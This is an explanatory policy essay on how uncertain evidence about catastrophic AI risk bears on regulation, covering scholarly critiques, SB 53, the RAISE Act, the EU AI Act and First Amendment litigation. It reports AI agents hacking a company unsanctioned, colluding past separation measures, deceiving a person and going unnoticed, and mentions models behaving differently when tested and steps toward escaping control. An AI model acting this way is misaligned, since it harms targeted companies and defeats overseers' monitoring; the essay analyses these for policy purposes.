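Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), all affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only in passing. At least two of them read each of the remaining 81 peer-reviewed papers.

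A review of papers on catastrophic AI risk found many bold claims with little support. Some papers relied on models of runaway growth or speculative calculations of tipping points. Others defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or feelings, and one predicted that machines would develop motives as they became aware of their own mortality. Few papers discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that any AI system depends on.

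The review thus mainly criticizes the reasoning about why a machine would turn against people (the second step) and why they could not stop it (the fifth). The criticism is fair for much of that literature, but a conclusion can be true even when the arguments for it are bad. The review's search also ended almost two years before the July attack, and it excluded work without peer review, although the three reviewers acknowledge that such work dominates the debate. That rule would also have excluded the reports from OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic.

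Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how AI is built into society. The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for that advice. The agents' access depended on shared software services, exposed credentials and how quickly a company's security team responded, none of which is part of a theory about a conscious machine.

#### Present harms

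The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender objected to prioritizing extinction risk. In *AI Causes Real Harm*, a 2023 essay for *Scientific American*, they pointed to wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as dangers of tools already on the market. They regarded AI's potential to wipe out humanity as imagined, and wanted policy to draw on research into what these tools do to people now.

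Hanna and Bender reject the first step of the extinction scenario because they see language models as machines that produce plausible text without understanding. The evidence from 2026 leaves open whether models understand anything, but it shows that a system can break into a company by producing text that other software carries out. Their argument about priorities does not depend on this, because a wrongful arrest is just as serious after the Hugging Face attack as before it. But unsanctioned hacking by AI agents is now also a present harm, so by their own standard it deserves attention.

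### Who gains from the warnings?

AI companies have reasons to talk about danger. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives draw attention to possible future harms to make discrimination, deepfakes and other present problems seem smaller. He says this also lets them claim that only they can control what they have built. His article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research.

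His main evidence is when people warned about AI and how they acted. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them then stopped developing them. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised the American companies' voluntary rules. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked than that they agreed on a plan.

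Executives may well have exploited the fear of extinction. Having a motive to make a claim does not make it false, but it is a reason to seek evidence from people without that motive, and such evidence now exists. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, reported it before knowing that OpenAI's agents were involved. OpenAI did not pay METR or Redwood, and AISI is a government body that had to admit its own mistakes.

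The incidents also fit the theory poorly. OpenAI's report helped show that the company had ignored warnings, and OpenAI delayed important training runs at what it calls significant cost. California and other plaintiffs have used the attack against OpenAI in court. Anthropic blamed its testing arrangements more than its models, the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to make its product sound uncontrollable.

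Kayser-Bril's argument still has force when a company is the only source of evidence for its claim. When a developer announces that its newest model has reached a critical level of hacking skill, the warning also advertises the model to governments and security firms. Such claims deserve more suspicion than incidents that outsiders have examined. Companies can also benefit when people worry less, and a vice president at one such company, Google, co-wrote the Noema essay with three others. But Google's interest is no better a reason to dismiss the essay's argument than a developer's interest is to dismiss its warning.

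### Fears that are no longer imagined

Premise 1 of the "imagined fears" argument is that people have predicted the harm but nobody has observed it. This is now false for several predictions. AI agents have attacked real companies without a human telling them to. They have cooperated despite measures meant to keep them apart, and at least one has tried to deceive a real person to complete its task. Developers have failed to notice such activity for days or, in Anthropic's case, months. One can still argue that these harms were small or that better testing would prevent them.

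An AI-assisted biological attack is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker because the most important step, the extra help that AI provides, remains uncertain. The danger of biological weapons is well established, and developers report that their models could help capable groups. However, the laboratory trial gives no clear sign that models help novices, and there is no public evidence that anyone has carried out a biological attack with AI's help.

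A permanent loss of control is also plausible, but the argument for it has more steps. The incidents support the first three and a small version of the fourth. In none of them did agents continue after people tried to shut them down, and Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out of the test environment. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The description is reasonable, but the prediction depends on how quickly agents' abilities grow compared with people's ability to monitor and stop them.

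Future evidence could strengthen or weaken this inference. An agent that hid from its developer after a shutdown, or kept copies of itself running on computers its developer could not reach, would be the first direct evidence for the fifth step. If more capable models went through several years of closely monitored tests with solvable tasks without further break-ins, the 2026 incidents would look more like a problem developers had learned to fix.

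## Which restrictions uncertain evidence can support

Evidence that is too weak to justify halting AI development may still justify a milder measure, such as requiring companies to report on their work while it continues. If the feared harm never comes, the reports will have taken some staff time, and lawmakers can repeal the requirement. For the invented $100 trillion disaster in the earlier examples, a $50 million reporting rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least one in two million, while the $500 billion delay had to lower it by at least one in 200.

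| Restriction | Cost if the fear is wrong | Benefit if the fear is right | Weak point in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing existing law | Legal fees and some excess caution | Deters smaller accidents | Proving fault and cause |
| Disclosure | Staff time, perhaps some trade secrets | Outsiders can spot weak safeguards | Compelled speech |
| Incident reporting | Paperwork about minor events | Others learn of a danger early | Compelled speech, though facts are easier to defend |
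| Outside audits | Fees and the risk of leaks | Finds safeguards that exist only on paper | Vague standards |
| Testing before release | A delay for every model | Catches the dangers that tests can detect | Prior restraint, if the tests concern a model's answers |
| Licensing | Long delays and fewer competitors | Keeps unproven models off the market | Prior restraint, or an agency without clear authority |
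| A pause | Every benefit of new models, for as long as it lasts | Time for research and defense | All of the above, and proof of likely harm if a judge orders it |

The table lists measures roughly from cheapest to most expensive, but the cheaper ones aren't always legally safer. Disclosure is among the cheapest, and AI companies already have a serious constitutional argument against it.

### Relying on existing law

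FIRE would start with the mildest measure, which is to rely on existing law. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues that existing law already covers many of the harms that worry lawmakers, including fraud, forgery, defamation and discrimination. Fraud is illegal whether someone commits it with a pen or a chatbot, and the person who broke the law is liable, not the tool. Where the law has gaps, FIRE would accept narrow rules aimed at unlawful conduct.

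This is a good answer for the harms on FIRE's list, which all have a human wrongdoer, but it is less complete for the attack on Hugging Face, which no person ordered. Even so, California is suing OpenAI under existing law, and if the state wins, developers will have a strong reason to contain their agents.

Liability works worst for catastrophes. A court cannot compensate people who are dead, and no company could pay for a global disaster. The threat of a lawsuit also deters less when the harm exceeds everything the defendant owns, a weakness the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

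Suppose a company with $1 trillion in assets plans to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If it considers only liability, it will refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removes the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 billion in expected damage. Its executives presumably also want to avoid a disaster that could kill them, but competition may still push them to take the risk.

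Existing law reduces the larger danger indirectly. A developer that improves its test environments to avoid paying damages for hacked websites also makes a worse escape less likely.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It defines catastrophic risk numerically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

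- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Nobody has to show that such an incident has ever happened for SB 53 to apply, but the law requires fairly little. Models count as frontier models if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, which gives them a reason to promise little in it.

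SB 53 was stricter at first. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes that the bill's supporters made to satisfy opponents, such as dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. Without audits, the state has trouble knowing whether a company follows its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

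New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's SB 53, dropping a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act also creates an office, funded by the developers, that can write rules and will publish a yearly report on AI safety.

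A short reporting deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident and the law covers it. Anthropic took three months to find its earliest break-in, so a deadline that started at discovery would have made no difference. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met these conditions. A law meant to give early warning should clearly cover an unsanctioned break-in at another company, even if the damage is small.

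### From audits to approval

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued before any harm occurred, but the bill was not a licensing scheme because no agency had to approve the model.

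Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not endorsing premise 4 when he vetoed the bill.

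Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which also selects models and developers by size. His objection about small models applies to that law too. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that California may then need more legislation. An incomplete rule is easier to accept if it only requires disclosure.

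The EU's AI Act comes closer to SB 1047. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the developer can dispute this. Systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, so predicted harm counts. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

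If the fear is exaggerated, these duties cost money and may delay some models in Europe. If it is justified, they could reveal a dangerous skill before millions of people have access to it. But most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so tests tied to a product launch would have come too late. SB 53 does require large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally.

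Some Americans want the federal government to have similar powers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a business group's plan that includes mandatory incident reports and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. This authority is less restrictive than the licensing of drugs or reactors, because a developer may deploy a model unless an official objects.

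Congress could also weaken the milder measures. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, now wants it to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would add audits for recursive self-improvement.

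### *X.AI v. Bonta*

In December 2025, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as where the data came from, whether the developer bought it and whether it includes personal information. The company argues that the requirement forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. The summaries don't cover catastrophic risks, but the company's speech argument could also apply to laws that require disclosures about them.

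Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he treated the summaries as commercial speech, which is closely tied to buying and selling and gets less protection than political speech. People choosing between models may want to know, for instance, whether a developer used medical data, and Bernal saw nothing political in that. The company said the law was an indirect attempt to influence its models' output, but he found no sign of this in the text.

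Bernal then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can fairly easily require a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts. *Central Hudson* (1980) is a stricter test, a form of intermediate scrutiny. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries met the *Zauderer* test, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, but not a likelihood. Evidence might still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California demands more than it needs.

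The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of the company's position and mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

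Transformer reports that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the transparency rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing, and each suit could suspend a law while AI capabilities grow. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the case to an existential risk, with a low probability but enormous consequences, which is much the way supporters of disclosure laws reason about AI.

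### Facts and forecasts

Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit had decided *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million publish a report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them. The business groups challenging the laws had asked for a preliminary injunction, so the court ruled only on which of their claims would probably succeed.

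The Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing these disclosures to product warnings for investors. The court treated the disclosures as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

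The court ruled against California's requirement that companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers. A company doesn't control those emissions and may have to estimate them from industry averages, so the judges considered such reports too remote from its own business to count as commercial speech. The requirement therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and it probably could not.

The climate-risk reporting requirement also failed. The majority said that SB 261 makes companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. The court contrasted this with factual reports about past emissions.

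Training-data summaries are much closer to the emissions figures, because they describe what a company has already done. California could therefore win *X.AI v. Bonta* and still lose a challenge to SB 53. Much of SB 53 also concerns facts, such as incidents that have occurred and security measures a developer has in place. But Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that both states' laws also require safety frameworks to explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that this requirement forces it to express an opinion on a disputed question about the future, and could cite Barthold and other skeptics to show how disputed the question is.

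An older Ninth Circuit decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), would help the developer. The court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and it found that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

California could reply that a frontier model is the developer's own product, whereas SB 261 covered the effects of the whole world's emissions on a company's business. It could add that an estimate of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is closer to a product warning than to a view on climate policy, and that SB 53's definition of catastrophe is less ideological than a term like hate speech because it is based on numbers of deaths and dollars. The developer also chooses its own thresholds, so it can write that it considers the danger remote. These are good arguments, but the last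 is weaker than it looks, since the companies in *Sanchez* could presumably have written that climate change posed little risk to them.

If the forecasts SB 53 requires are vulnerable to challenge, lawmakers could instead ask developers for more facts, such as which tests they ran, what the model did, and how often an agent left its environment. Readers could then make their own predictions. This requirement would be easier to defend, but it would leave out useful information, because a developer often knows more about what its next model may be able to do than its test results show.

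*Sanchez* also has an awkward consequence for people who prefer mild rules. The court mentioned direct regulation of emissions as one of the less restrictive ways to reduce them. Applied to AI, this reasoning could make it easier for a state to require secure test environments than to require a written discussion of the risk of escape. Under the First Amendment, a rule about conduct can be a smaller burden than a rule about speech that costs less to follow. A legislature that starts with disclosure because the evidence is uncertain may therefore choose the measure that is hardest to defend on uncertain evidence.

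The decision may not last, because the panel was divided. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked SB 253 entirely, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. He did not think emissions figures become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. If a higher court agreed with him, more of SB 53 would be at risk, though California could still argue that the reports describe the product AI companies' customers are deciding whether to buy.

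### Rules that tighten after a warning

A legislature can pass a mild rule now and state in advance what would make it stricter. For example, a law might require ordinary incident reports from every large developer, and add an outside security review if a model can break into well-defended networks. If an agent reached another company's systems without permission, the developer would have to stop similar runs until it had found and fixed the cause.

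Such a rule gives opponents of restriction some of what premise 4 requires, because the expensive duties apply only after something observable has happened. It gives people who fear a catastrophe a response that is already law when the warning comes. In exchange, opponents have to accept that a test result or a minor break-in can justify a restriction, and their critics have to allow development to continue until such evidence appears.

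Who bears the burden of proof depends on what triggers a rule's stricter duties. If the duties begin when tests *show* that a model has a dangerous skill, an unclear result leaves the developer free to continue. If they begin when the developer *cannot rule out* the skill, the same result triggers them. In August, OpenAI said that its Astra-class models "may have" critical hacking capabilities, which would probably have triggered only the second rule.

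Developers can game any of these triggers. A company that runs its own tests can avoid looking hard for a skill that would trigger restrictions. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended this. Outside testers help more with the first problem than with the second. Incident triggers also create a bad incentive because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents and face more restrictions than a careless one. Lighter penalties for prompt reports and heavy ones for concealment would reduce that effect.

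A threshold based on computing power is easy to measure, but a developer can stay just below it, and it becomes outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given skill to a third each year, a skill that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about a ninth of that in two years, and a threshold set at 10<sup>26</sup> will no longer cover models that have it. New York's final law instead uses revenue to decide which frontier developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That spares small firms, but it could also spare a well-funded laboratory that has a very capable model and few customers.

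Legislatures can let an agency update such thresholds. SB 53 originally allowed the attorney general to adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced this with yearly recommendations from the state's technology department. The change protects companies from sudden revisions, but the public has to wait for another vote if the threshold turns out to be wrong.

A trigger can also come too late because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a skill doubles every four months and the required safeguards take six months to install. In those six months, the skill will grow to about 2.8 times its level at the trigger. The developer would have to set the trigger at roughly a third of the dangerous level, or stop development until the safeguards are ready. A trigger based on incidents works only if the first serious incident is survivable.

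### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of a restriction get it before the danger is proved, and opponents have to accept it only for a limited time.

The record of sunset clauses is mixed. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then repeatedly renewed some of them until they lapsed in 2020. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired on schedule in 2004, after ten years. Both results probably had as much to do with politics as with evidence about whether the laws worked. Under a sunset clause, legislators must renew a law or let it lapse, but they don't have to study its effects first.

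For AI, a sunset clause should therefore come with a duty to collect evidence. A one-year limit on training larger models might require developers to let outside researchers test whether the developers can contain their existing models, with a public report due two months before the vote on renewal. If the tests went well, lawmakers would have a reason to let the limit lapse. A company might behave unusually well for that year or simply wait for the limit to expire, so the report would also have to cover what happened before the limit began.

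An expiry date is less useful for a reporting rule, which costs little to keep and becomes more informative as the reports accumulate. It makes most sense for a pause, because a mistaken pause does more harm every month it continues. With an expiry date, supporters have to win a second vote to extend the pause, instead of opponents having to win a repeal to end it. When the evidence is uncertain and the legislature is divided, that difference may decide how long the pause lasts.
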